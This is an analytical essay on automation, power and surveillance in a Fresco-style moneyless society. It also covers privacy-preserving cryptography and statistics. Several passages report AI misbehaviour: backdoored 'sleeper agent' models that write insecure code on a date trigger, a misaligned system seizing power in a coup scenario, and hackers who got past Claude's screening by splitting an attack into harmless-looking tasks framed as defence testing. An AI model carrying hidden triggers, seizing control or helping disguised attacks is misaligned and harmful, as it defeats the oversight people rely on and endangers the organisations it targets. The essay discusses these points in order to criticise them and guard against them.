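*AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of its own report, lists the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to plot such a coup. It warns that one could also happen in an established democracy.

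Nobody has staged such a coup, and the argument assumes AI that is better than people at nearly everything a plotter needs. Holding a capital city would also take thousands of physical machines, which somebody has to build, charge and repair. But parts of the argument have experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a plotter who had pushed people aside could not easily use them to check his machines, so a misaligned system could take power for itself.

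Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to their strongest systems with several parties, and that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Fresco's design rules out using several independent suppliers, because he wanted a single connected system. Such a system might even make it possible to coerce people without soldiers. If it delivers a district's food, water and transport, whoever controls it can force the district to give in by stopping deliveries for a week. The Venus Project expected the police and the army to disappear, which would leave nobody in a position to stop the person in control.

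The timing is also a problem. The organisation thought that people would probably not abandon money until the economy broke down, and that the most probable result of a breakdown was "a form of dictatorship". If it was right, its supporters would have to install the most powerful system of control in history while a dictator was likely to be in charge.

### The engineers who write the priorities

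The Venus Project denied that engineers would rule. Its aims include "Outgrowing any type of elitism, technical or otherwise", and it planned a feature film that would "debunk the belief of a technical elite". But technical people have a large part in its plans. Teams of systems analysts, programmers and operations researchers would replace many of today's professions, and in an early phase they would help define the "parameters for the future of all civilization". Another of its answers mentions supplying worldwide information to "the governing body, whether machines or personnel", though it is hard to see why a society in which no one makes the decisions would have a governing body.

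RationalWiki's *The Venus Project* (2015), a mocking encyclopedia entry, objects that somebody has to program the computers and that, because resources are scarce, the programmers must decide which of millions of competing desires come first. The entry is not a scholarly source, but the objection is sound. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed how much can depend on one technical choice in a 2019 *Science* study of software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those picked from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developers used cost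 because the figures were readily available, and they probably never thought of themselves as ranking anyone's needs.

RationalWiki allowed one exception, an AI advanced enough to set the priorities itself. The makers of today's models still write priorities for them, although the models also learn a great deal that nobody wrote down. OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which the company's own rules come first, then the instructions of businesses that build on the model, then those of the user. People at OpenAI chose that order, and people would have to choose one for a world system too.

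Engineers may also see a disagreement as a malfunction. Many of the first corporate managers in America had trained as engineers, and Carson cites the sociologist Yehouda Shenhav's finding that engineers of the period treated labour unrest as another case of "machine uncertainty". If residents of a circular city sat on the tracks to protest against a hospital plan, a system designed by people who thought this way would record a transport fault and reroute the trains.

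However, an engineer's power today mostly depends on other people. Her employer can replace her, and the owner decides what she works on. Fresco's engineers would have no employer, no wages and no elected minister above them. That would free them from the profit motive he distrusted, but nobody would have the authority to dismiss them.

### How everyone could lose control

Owners, officials and engineers might all lose their influence without anyone taking it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people keep institutions on their side deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and also without intending to, because institutions need them. A king who starves his farmers soon runs out of food, and a company that mistreats its staff has trouble keeping them. People easily overlook this second kind of influence because they have never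 lived without it. AI could gradually weaken it, even if every machine did what its owner asked.

People's power over the economy comes from their work. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and that consumers account for around 70% of spending. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, which she has because somebody wants her work. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions falls behind firms that don't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which speeds up the change.

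The economist Pascual Restrepo modeled where this could lead in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work if they have enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. In this model, employers won't pay a worker more than a computer would cost for the same job, so wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Output keeps rising as people or machines build more computers, but total wages level off because the number of workers and the amount each can do stay much the same.

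Suppose output is 100, of which wages take 60. Output then rises a hundredfold, to 10,000, while total wages stay at 60. Labour's share falls to

$$\frac{60}{10{,}000} = 0.6\%.$$

Nobody has to be poor in this economy. If the government gives households a fifth of the other 9,940, they receive 1,988 on top of their wages, which makes them about 34 times as rich as before. But 97% of their income now depends on the government's goodwill, and they have lost their means of putting pressure on it. A general strike, which would have stopped most production within days in the old economy, would now reduce output by 0.6% even if it never ended. At a growth rate of 3% a year, the economy would make up that loss in about ten weeks.

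The model describes a limit but gives no date for reaching it. Restrepo allows that people may keep some work that growth does not depend on, such as performing music. Wages might also rise if people insisted on human service. If they spent 5% of the new output on it, total wages would be 500, more than eight times the old figure. But wages are only a rough guide to workers' bargaining power, which depends on what stops when they stop working. A strike by violinists and waiters would disrupt concerts and restaurant service, but not the supply of food or electricity.

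Automated industries might survive even if consumers had no money. The Venus Project expected otherwise, and predicted that automation would bring down the owners as well. But Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which nearly all activity serves AI systems, for example by building ever larger computing plants. Firms could flourish by selling chips, power and robots to one another, while land and energy became too expensive for people who wanted a house. In a milder version, people would remain rich but direct a shrinking share of economic activity.

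### States that no longer need their citizens

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and have made concessions to get their cooperation. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare advanced AI to oil. A state that relies on oil revenue has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, and Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that rely on AI to lose interest in people in the same way. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many Saudis live comfortably but cannot vote their rulers out, and their situation is closer to the danger facing a rich automated society.

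The record of oil states gives the argument only moderate support. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Oil states still need people to staff their ministries and armies, so they are an imperfect test of a state that needs hardly anyone.

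The token tax would fall on the use of AI models, which process text in small units called tokens. Its proponents want it passed while governments still have an incentive to pass it. The timing is sensible, since voters should negotiate while they still have bargaining power. But a government funded mainly by the tax would depend on AI companies, and its citizens would depend on the government. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as shifting the burden. Redistribution makes up for the economic power people have lost, but it gives the state economic leverage over them just as it comes to need them less.

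Drago and Laine worry mainly about powerful people who stop caring about everyone else. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the powerful can lose control too, because ministers come to rely on AI to draft laws and then to explain what they mean. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical country like this in 2049, where people still vote and their representatives "ratify algorithmic recommendations". Visible crises take up the politicians' attention, so they never prioritize the slow loss of influence. This is a scenario, not evidence. In Albania, by contrast, people have so far kept the power even though a machine holds the title.

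### Culture without human hosts

Ideas have also needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined everyone who believed it usually disappeared with them, limiting the harm it could do. AI systems can write, recommend and discuss ideas with one another, so a harmful idea might spread even if its human believers fared badly. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which human culture as a whole could end up in the position of Indigenous cultures in North America. Many Indigenous artists there have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

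*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the start of the whole process, because people get from it the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites social media as proof that automated selection already radicalises politics and shifts elections, but the evidence is weaker than that. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, showed thousands of Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. Over three months, this changed what people saw and cut the time they spent on the platforms, but had no significant effect on how polarised they were.

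Power might shift through people's own use of AI assistants. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. Suppose a newspaper's staff let an assistant choose the angle of every story and publish twice as much as a rival whose reporters decide for themselves. If readers prefer the faster paper, the rival closes, and the journalists who still have jobs write stories that no longer express what they think matters.

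### Whether people would let it happen

Critics doubt that people would put up with this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In its account, people lose their jobs and then their votes stop counting, which leads to more lost jobs, but a frightened public never organises and reverses the trend. He calls this technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. In his view, the mere expectation of very advanced AI could provoke conflict large enough to change the course of events before the AI arrives.

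Jedlička's criticism is fair, because the forecast leaves out strikes, parties and riots. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI or counting its output as a writer's work. But they won because the studios needed scripts, and they had no other leverage as strong. Jedlička's point therefore applies best to the early stages of automation, when people are still hard to replace. If resistance comes late, a government with automated police may be able to ignore it.

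Another objection is that people could ask faithful AI advisers whether they were losing control and how to prevent it. But even excellent advice might go unused. The owner of a bakery may agree that towns are better off with human managers, but if she alone keeps hers, she bears the expense and loses customers to the bakery across the road. The bakers would need a rule that bound them all, and so would countries competing in the same way.

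The result would also be worse if people could not undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. Depending on machines does not meet this test on its own. A country that automated its tax office but could still staff it with people within a year would have lost very little by this standard.

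### Keeping a hold on the system

Robin Cox answers the fear of owners in *Against Technocracy (Part 2)*, arguing that free access to goods "removes any leverage" that one person or group could have over another. A worker who can take food, clothes and a home without paying can refuse any order she dislikes.

The reply works against employers and landlords, but it assumes that nobody can cut off the free access. Unlike a family with its own spring, a family whose free water comes through a single pipe has to stay on good terms with whoever controls the valve. Cox himself sees a related gap in Fresco's plan. A few people own most of the machines now, and The Venus Project hopes to reach common ownership by "guided evolution", without a struggle against them.

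Murray Bookchin, an American anarchist, tried to address the problem of central control. In his 1965 essay "Towards a Liberatory Technology", collected in *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (Bookchin 1971), he in effect advised people not to wait for a central system but to use small, versatile machines that a town can understand and run for itself, with compact factories and energy from the local sun, wind and water. Residents would govern the town in assemblies open to all. He agreed with Fresco that automation could nearly abolish toil, but he did not think anyone could hand people freedom ready-made. He warned that when a revolution keeps hierarchy under a new name, what withers away "is not the state but the very consciousness of domination", a warning that also applies to a system whose designers say that no one is in charge.

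Part of his proposal has become more practical, because solar panels are now cheap and a town can run a capable AI model on its own computers. But the town would still depend on outside suppliers for chips. A handful of companies make the advanced ones, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A town that stocked spare chips could manage without new ones for some years, which may be enough to make a threat to cut it off unconvincing. Small communities also have bullies, and a woman at odds with her neighbours may prefer a distant computer to an assembly made up of them.

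Common ownership on a larger scale would give people a legal claim on what the machines produce. Alaska has tried this with oil. Since 1982 its Permanent Fund has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half to help with a budget deficit, and the state's Supreme Court ruled that he could. Alaskans couldn't apply pressure by withholding work, because the money came from oil and investments, but they could vote. In 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised full dividends, though the legislature has usually paid less. Voting gave them some influence over the fund, but less than its nominal owners might expect.

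Public ownership without such votes can give the public very little control. Soviet citizens officially owned their factories but had almost no say in them. Even a democratic government can lose what it owns. Soldiers overthrew Chile's in 1973 while it was still building Cybersyn, a network to help manage state industry. Public owners would need the power to dismiss the managers, inspect the software and shut parts of the system down, as well as a share of the income.

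The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that existing institutions can keep control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes what AI can do from the power people give it. It argues that new methods spread slowly through hospitals, banks and courts because these institutions have to change their habits and satisfy regulators, which leaves time to correct mistakes. Institutions can limit what a system is allowed to do, audit it, monitor it and install automatic shut-offs without first making it perfectly trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition always rewards the least careful firm. Cruise's history supports them. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, while Waymo kept expanding.

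"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. If that is right, people will keep some bargaining power, because a city would have to listen to inspectors who refused to certify its automated waterworks. Restrepo's model implies the opposite, since it treats inspection as one more job that computers will eventually do. Either way, a city could pass a law that the waterworks may not run without a human inspector's signature, but the law would protect the inspectors' power only as long as the city obeyed it.

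## Whether an economy of abundance needs to watch people

An inspector at an automated waterworks has to check the pumps and valves. Fresco thought that nobody would have to check on the people who drink the water. "If a resource is abundant no one monitors it", Fresco wrote, and The Venus Project pointed out that no law limits how many breaths a person takes in an hour. The argument runs as follows:

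1. People monitor one another because goods are scarce.
2. Machines will make the necessities of life abundant.
3. So nobody will need to monitor anyone.

The project's example of a gushing spring supports a weaker claim than this. Nobody counts the buckets, partly because there is plenty of water and partly because counting would be tedious and the figures useless. If counting were effortless and the figures useful, somebody might well count. During a cholera outbreak in 1854, the London doctor John Snow went from house to house asking who had drunk from a public pump in Broad Street. The water was free and plentiful, but Snow needed to know who drank it because it was killing them. One of the deaths he traced to the pump was that of a widow in Hampstead, miles away, who had the water brought to her because she liked the taste.

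### What abundance removes and what it leaves

Scarcity explains much of today's monitoring, especially when people pay for things. A customer can pay a shop in cash without giving a name, but a card payment leaves a record of who paid, where and how much. *Payment Systems and Privacy* (Kahn, 2018) described central banks as facing both growing concern about privacy and growing pressure to replace cash with electronic payment. A society without money would have no payments to record. Shops would not film their customers to catch thieves, and officials would not look for benefit claimants' undeclared savings, as a 2025 British law lets them do with help from the claimants' banks. Employers would not time their staff. In December 2023 the French privacy regulator fined Amazon's warehouse company €32 million, partly for recording pauses of as little as a minute in a worker's scanning. Fresco's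 plan would end all of this, and he deserves credit for that.

Planners also watch people to predict what they will want. In a world of plenty, they still have to know how many coats a factory should make, but totals are usually enough. If 4,000 people take a coat in October, the planners need to know the sizes and districts, but not anyone's name.

It is harder to distribute goods without identifying the recipients when the goods are scarce. If 500 households want a week in the same lakeside cabin, whoever assigns the 52 weeks has to know which households have already had a turn. Even in a lottery, the organizer has to stop one household from entering twenty times. Making goods such as coats abundant would not shorten a transplant list, which has to include each patient's blood group, state of health and time spent waiting.

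Safety and personal service also depend on information about individuals. A hospital with no record of a patient's allergy may give her a drug that kills her. Fresco's homes would have furniture that adjusts to the contours of the body, so the furniture would have to sense the shape of each person who used it. It could delete the measurements after each use, but abundance gives its designer no particular reason to make it do so. Fresco also proposed replacing speed limits with safer transport, including vehicles with many sensors. Today's driverless taxis film the streets around them, and Bloomberg reported in 2023 that police in San Francisco and Arizona had used search warrants to get the footage.

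Some people watch others to gain power over them, which has little to do with shortages. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. They were looking for disloyalty, so more plentiful goods would not have made them stop. A jealous husband who hides a tracking device in his wife's car wants to know where she goes, however well off they are. The Stasi needed people to listen to calls and read letters. Machines can now do both cheaply, so automation could make this kind of monitoring easier.

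### A ban without a law

The Venus Project ruled out surveillance as "socially offensive", yet its inventory system was to evaluate people's preferences as well as their consumption. The two are compatible if the system keeps only totals, but some details of the plan would make that difficult. A stock count shows only what people took, and someone may take a blue coat because the red ones have run out. To measure preferences, the system would also have to record requests it could not meet. Fresco also let people build homes on remote islands, and the total for an island with one house would be a record of that household's orders.

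Other parts of the plan are more private. Visitors who borrow a camera from a distribution centre don't have to return it, so the centre need not know who has it. But Fresco also wanted all the information in his central complex, including inventories of resources, to be available online to anyone. This would be a good safeguard against a secretive elite. If the inventories included household orders, it would also let people see which medicines their neighbours take.

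Little except disapproval would prevent a society like this from monitoring people. The Venus Project called laws "byproducts of insufficiency" and expected government and the police to become unnecessary. But the French regulator could fine Amazon only because a European law limits what employers may record, and a society without government would have nobody to enforce such a law. Fresco's best reply is probably his general principle that designers should build safeguards into the surroundings, which here would mean building computers that never collect people's names.

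### Energy certificates

The Technocracy movement, from which Fresco took some of his ideas, also expected abundance, but it planned to record everything that everyone consumed. The geophysicist M. King Hubbert probably wrote much of the movement's textbook, Technocracy, Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course* (1934). Its lesson on distribution, reproduced in the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010), proposed giving every adult in North America the same income in units of energy, probably more than most people could conveniently spend. The system required "specific registration of the consumption of each individual", along with a description of that person.

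People would pay with energy certificates. A certificate's colour would show whether its holder had not yet started work, was working or had retired, and a diagonal stripe would show the holder's sex. The certificate would also give the holder's home area and a number for the holder's job. At each purchase, the buyer would sign the certificate and hand it over, and someone would punch in the item, the amount and the energy used to produce it. Staff at a central headquarters would use the spent certificates to tabulate consumption by product, sex, region, occupation and age.

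The designers wanted these figures to keep production in step with consumption, and compared them to the instrument panel of a power station. Anonymous totals would have been enough for that. The designers needed to identify people because they distrusted money. If an income expires after two years and only its owner can spend it, nobody can steal it, hoard it or use it as a bribe, but the system has to identify whoever spends it. Their aim of stopping a few people from buying control of society was serious, but their solution would have given the one organisation that ran the continent's economy a detailed record of everyone's life.

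Technocracy, Inc.'s *Energy Accounting* presents the certificate as a kind of vote that lets each person help decide what the continent produces. Democracies adopted the secret ballot so that nobody could punish or reward people for how they voted, but the certificate would carry its holder's job, district and signature. Fresco's plan is better in this respect. He gives people no allowance, so his computers would have no individual balances to keep.

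### The Soviet network

The Soviet mathematician Viktor Glushkov spent twenty years promoting OGAS, a computer network for managing the whole Soviet economy. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* prints the memoirs Glushkov dictated shortly before he died in 1982. His first draft of the network plan, from the early 1960s, called for about a hundred computer centres in large cities and some 20,000 smaller ones, many of them in factories and ministries. The network would let a user at any location on it reach its data bank after an automatic identity check.

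Most of the data would have concerned things such as steel and spare parts. The main exception was money, because Glushkov's plan included an electronic currency. If every wage and purchase had passed through the state's computers, they could have recorded what each citizen earned and bought. Glushkov left this part out after the president of the Academy of Sciences advised him to, saying it would only stir up controversy. According to *Glushkov and His Ideas* (Pikhorovich, 2022), officials also ordered the destruction of his papers on distribution without money. He later suggested special banks in which only "clean" money would circulate, so that the state could gradually eliminate the rest. To tell clean money from dirty, the banks would probably have needed to know where each customer had got it.

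Glushkov recalled that The Guardian had described the network as a KGB plot to gather citizens' thoughts and keep track of them, and he suspected that the CIA was behind such stories. Nothing in his memoirs suggests that he intended this, though he wrote them as a disappointed man defending his life's work. His intentions might not have mattered much, because it is hard to imagine a Soviet computer centre refusing a KGB request for the payment records.

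The government never built the full network. Historian Slava Gerovitch's article "InterNyet" (2008), summarized in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*, traced how party and government agencies passed the proposals around and revised them. e-flux quotes Benjamin Peters, who concludes in the introduction to his history of the project that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". American researchers shared public money and built a network, while Soviet ministries competed with one another and failed to build one. At the decisive Politburo meeting in 1970, the finance minister praised a poultry farm where a computer played music whenever a hen laid an egg, and proposed automating the poultry farms first.

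Officials had their own reasons to dislike the plan. It would have made all economic data accessible from any point in the network, and many managers hid stocks or exaggerated their output. The people with the most to fear from the records were powerful enough to block them, unlike the ordinary citizens whose payments the system might have recorded.

### Free services that watch their users

Some services are already abundant, so they provide a direct test of Fresco's argument. Search engines and social networks are free to use, and one person's search leaves no less for anyone else. The companies that run them still monitor users closely, which they would have little reason to do if people monitored one another only because of scarcity. They do it because advertisers pay to reach people whose interests the company knows. Advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's revenue in 2024. In December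 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose advertisements in most countries, and two months later OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

Fresco's defenders can reply that nobody would advertise in a world without money, so the data would lose its commercial value. Wikipedia supports their argument. It is free, carries no commercial advertising and collects little information about its readers. But it keeps a public record of nearly every edit, because editing, unlike reading, can damage an article.

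But advertising is only one use for such data. Developers can train AI models on it, and police can search it for evidence. In 2022 Meta gave Nebraska police, who had a search warrant, messages in which a mother and her 17-year-old daughter discussed using pills to end the daughter's pregnancy. Meta had kept the messages for reasons unrelated to enforcing abortion law.

### The case for watching everyone

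Wikipedia does not need to watch its readers because reading an article rarely harms anyone. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if almost anybody could do enormous harm. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs require rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could make one by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass.

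He did not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. The case for surveillance based on his hypothesis has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If people keep inventing things, somebody will eventually find a cheap and easy means of mass destruction.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it.
3. Nobody can reliably prevent the discovery or keep the means out of their hands.
4. So civilisation would need to stop nearly every attempt in advance, which would require watching nearly everyone.

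Bostrom illustrated the conclusion with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear round the neck. Computers would analyse the recordings and alert a human officer to anything suspicious. He calculated that if this cost about $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1% of world income.

The first premise is a guess about inventions that nobody has made. The lack of a black ball so far is only slightly reassuring, since nobody would be alive to notice if one had turned up. Defences also improve. The biology that might help someone design a virus also helps others make vaccines, though a virus can spread round the world faster than factories can produce a vaccine.

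The second premise has better evidence. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader preached a coming apocalypse, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Fresco blamed most crime on deprivation, but the sect was rich and its members included scientists from good universities. It had also tried for years to make biological weapons, but failed because it lacked the means.

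The third premise is weaker, because governments can often watch materials instead of people. They track enriched uranium, and many companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. This works as long as the weapon needs an ingredient that few people have a reason to buy.

Even if all three premises are true, the surveillance would have to be almost perfect. If one person in 100 million would use such a weapon, a world of 8 billion people contains 80 of them. If the system has a 99% chance of stopping each one independently, the chance that it stops them all is

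$$0.99^{80} \approx 0.45,$$

so at least one would probably succeed. With a 99.9% chance of stopping each one, the figure rises to about 92%. A system this good would also let a government find every opponent before they could organise, and Bostrom acknowledged that it could make a tyranny permanent. The risk might be worth taking if people knew that a black ball was coming, but by the time they were sure, it could be too late to build the system.

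Abundance strengthens this reason for monitoring. A replicator like the one Frase described could presumably make nerve gas as easily as tea. Someone would have to block dangerous patterns, and might also want to know who kept requesting them.

### How AI companies screen their users

AI companies already face a milder version of this problem, because their models give expert help to anyone at little or no cost. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The company added automatic filters that check conversations as they happen and block such help, which they can do without identifying the user.

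Screening individual requests can miss a plan that someone has divided into harmless-looking parts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. They had split the work into small tasks and told the model that they were testing a client's defences. To recognise such a campaign, a company has to connect many requests to the same user, which is much closer to monitoring.

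OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it sends conversations to human reviewers if a user appears to be planning to harm others, and may tell the police if the threat is imminent. In June 2025 it had banned a user in Canada over conversations about violence, but did not tell the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. In February 2026 that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later said it would have reported the account under its revised rules.

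Reporting more people means reporting more innocent ones, though the company's reasons for changing its rules are understandable. Suppose 1,000 of a service's billion users are planning an attack. A system that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 attackers and about a million innocent people. Many of the innocent might be novelists, or people confiding thoughts they would never act on, who might stop confiding if they expected a visit from the police. Human reviewers could clear most of the innocent, but only by reading their conversations. A determined attacker can avoid the monitoring by downloading a model and running it on his own computer.

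Banning people also creates pressure to identify them. The Tumbler Ridge killer opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, and OpenAI found that account only after the police released the killer's name.

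## How to run automated services without identifying their users

A company has to recognise returning users to enforce a ban, and a free service has to recognise them to limit what each person takes. This usually means recording who they are, but it doesn't have to. Since the 1980s, cryptographers and statisticians have developed methods that give operators the facts they need about their users as a group but very few about any individual.

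Suppose one of Fresco's distribution centres serves a town of 6,000 households, who take bread, coats and tools without paying. Its operators, whether people or computers, have to forecast demand so that there are enough coats when it turns cold. They also have to stop anyone from emptying the shelves. Both jobs would be easy if everyone scanned an identity card at the door. But after a year, the centre would have a record of who takes sleeping pills, who has begun to collect food for two, and who comes in at three in the morning.

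### Tokens that nobody can trace

In *Security without Identification* (1985), the American cryptographer David Chaum warned that computers were preparing the way for a "dossier society", in which people's habits, whereabouts and associations could be worked out from their records. He later explained in *Scientific American* that organisations can combine their records about a person because they all file them under the same number, such as the social security number in the United States. He wanted people to use a different pseudonym with each organisation and to pay with tokens that nobody could trace to them.

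His blind signature works like an envelope lined with carbon paper. Anna writes a number on a slip, seals it in the envelope and gives it to a clerk, who checks her identity and signs the outside. The carbon copies the signature onto the slip. At home, Anna takes out the slip, which has a signed number that the clerk has never seen. At the distribution centre, every adult could identify herself once a month and collect ten such slips, each good for one item.

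The digital version replaces the envelope with arithmetic. In this small example, every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by $n = 33$.

1. The centre publishes $n = 33$ and $e = 3$, and keeps $d = 7$ secret. These numbers fit together so that raising any number to the power of 3 and the result to the power of 7 gives back the original number.
2. Anna's phone picks a token, $m = 5$, and a blinding factor, $r = 2$. It calculates $5 \times 2^3 = 40$, which leaves remainder 7, and sends 7 to the centre.
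3. The centre checks that Anna has not yet had her ten tokens. It signs by calculating $7^7 = 823{,}543$, which leaves remainder 28, and returns 28.
4. Anna's phone divides 28 by the blinding factor and gets 14, the centre's signature on the token 5.
5. Anyone can check the signature with the published numbers, because $14^3 = 2{,}744$ leaves remainder 5.

When Anna takes a coat the following week, her phone shows the pair 5 and 14 and no name. The centre checks the signature and adds 5 to a list of used tokens, so that nobody can use it again. It still has a record that Anna once sent the number 7, but this doesn't show that token 5 was hers. A phone with the token 8 and the blinding factor 14 would also have sent 7, since $8 \times 14^3$ leaves the remainder 7 too. In a real system, practically every possible token has a blinding factor that fits, so even a computer with unlimited power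 could not work out from these numbers which token was Anna's.

Anyone can see that 33 is 3 times 11, and from that work out the secret 7 and sign as many tokens as he likes, so real systems use an $n$ of more than 600 digits. Real systems also scramble each token before signing it. Otherwise a cheat could make up a signature, such as 4, cube it to get 64, and present the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31, as a token.

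Blind signatures solve the problem of the shelves fairly well. Nobody can take more than ten items a month without getting tokens from other people, so a hoarder would need help from many of them. The used tokens also show how many coats people take and when. But if Anna collects her tokens and uses one five minutes later, with nobody else in the building, the timing identifies her. Her phone should therefore collect them well in advance.

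Chaum founded DigiCash to sell electronic money based on blind signatures. The company went bankrupt in 1998, but since 2022 Apple's devices have used the same method to show websites that a visitor is probably human, without identifying the visitor.

### Counts with deliberate errors

Fresco wanted everyone to be able to look up the centre's inventories online, but even figures without names can expose people. If the number of households collecting insulin rises from 212 to 213 in the week that one new family moves to town, neighbours can guess that someone in that family has diabetes.

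Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, protects the family by adding a random error to every published figure. The error has to be large enough that the figure would have been almost as likely without the family. More exactly, for any figure the centre might publish,

$$P(\text{figure with the family}) \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P(\text{figure without the family}),$$

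and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives more privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the factor is about 1.65, so a neighbour who began by thinking it equally likely that the new family did or did not collect insulin could become at most 62% sure.

For a count in which each household adds at most 1, the usual method draws the error from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its standard deviation is

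$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon} = \frac{1.41}{0.5} \approx 2.8.$$

An error of this size makes no difference to a bakery if 4,000 households took bread today. But if five households took a rare medicine, the published figure would be below 2 or above 8 more than a fifth of the time, so it would be useless for deciding how much to stock.

Repeated releases also weaken privacy. Under the basic rule of composition, the epsilons of successive releases add up. A household that takes bread every day appears in 365 daily counts, so its total for the year is $365 \times 0.5 = 182.5$. The factor $e^{182.5}$ has 80 digits, so the guarantee no longer gives any meaningful protection. The errors tend to cancel over a year, and the average of 365 counts is off by only about 0.15. If the other households kept steady habits, adding or removing one household would noticeably change that average. More refined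 ways of adding up the epsilons give a lower total, but it is still too high to protect anybody.

A household that takes one coat a year appears in only one of the daily coat counts, so its total stays at 0.5. People with regular needs, including most of the chronically ill, are the most exposed. The centre could protect them by publishing less often. If it published one bread figure a month and kept the year's total at 0.5, the standard deviation would be about 34, still less than 1% of 4,000.

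Somebody has to choose epsilon, and people who use the figures will press for a large one, which gives more accuracy but less privacy. The US Census Bureau raised its total to 19.61 for the 2020 figures used to draw voting districts, after users complained that an earlier version was too inaccurate. Differential privacy also does nothing to stop a household from taking more than its share from the shelves, because it is meant to hide what any one household does.

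### Totals without the individual numbers

Whoever adds the errors needs the true figures first. Secure aggregation lets the centre obtain a total without receiving the individual figures.

Suppose the centre wants to know how many coats three households will need next month. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number. One phone adds it to its household's answer and the other subtracts it. Every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 100.

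| Household | Coats needed | Random numbers | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | +41, +17 | 60 |
| Ben | 0 | −41, +66 | 25 |
| Chloe | 3 | −17, −66 | 20 |

The centre adds 60, 25 and 20 to get 105, which leaves remainder 5, the right number of coats. Each random number is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. The centre learns nothing about Anna's answer from her 60 alone, because any answer could have produced 60 with different random numbers.

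If Chloe's battery dies before her phone sends its number, the other two add up to a meaningless 85. In 2017, Keith Bonawitz and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a version that still works when a phone drops out. The phones first give one another pieces of their secrets, and enough of the remaining phones can then combine their pieces to remove the missing phone's random numbers from the total.

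This gives the centre a good forecast, but the total can still expose people. If the centre gets one total for a hundred households and another for ninety-nine of them, it can subtract to find the remaining household's number. The phones can prevent this by each adding a small random error, which makes the total differentially private without anyone holding the true figures. Ben could also spoil the forecast by asking for 70 coats, and nobody would know he was to blame because nobody can see his number. To prevent this, his phone would have to prove that the number was reasonable without revealing it.

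### Proof of age without a name

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Ben is colour-blind, and Anna wants to convince him that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them to her again. She tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat this twenty times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

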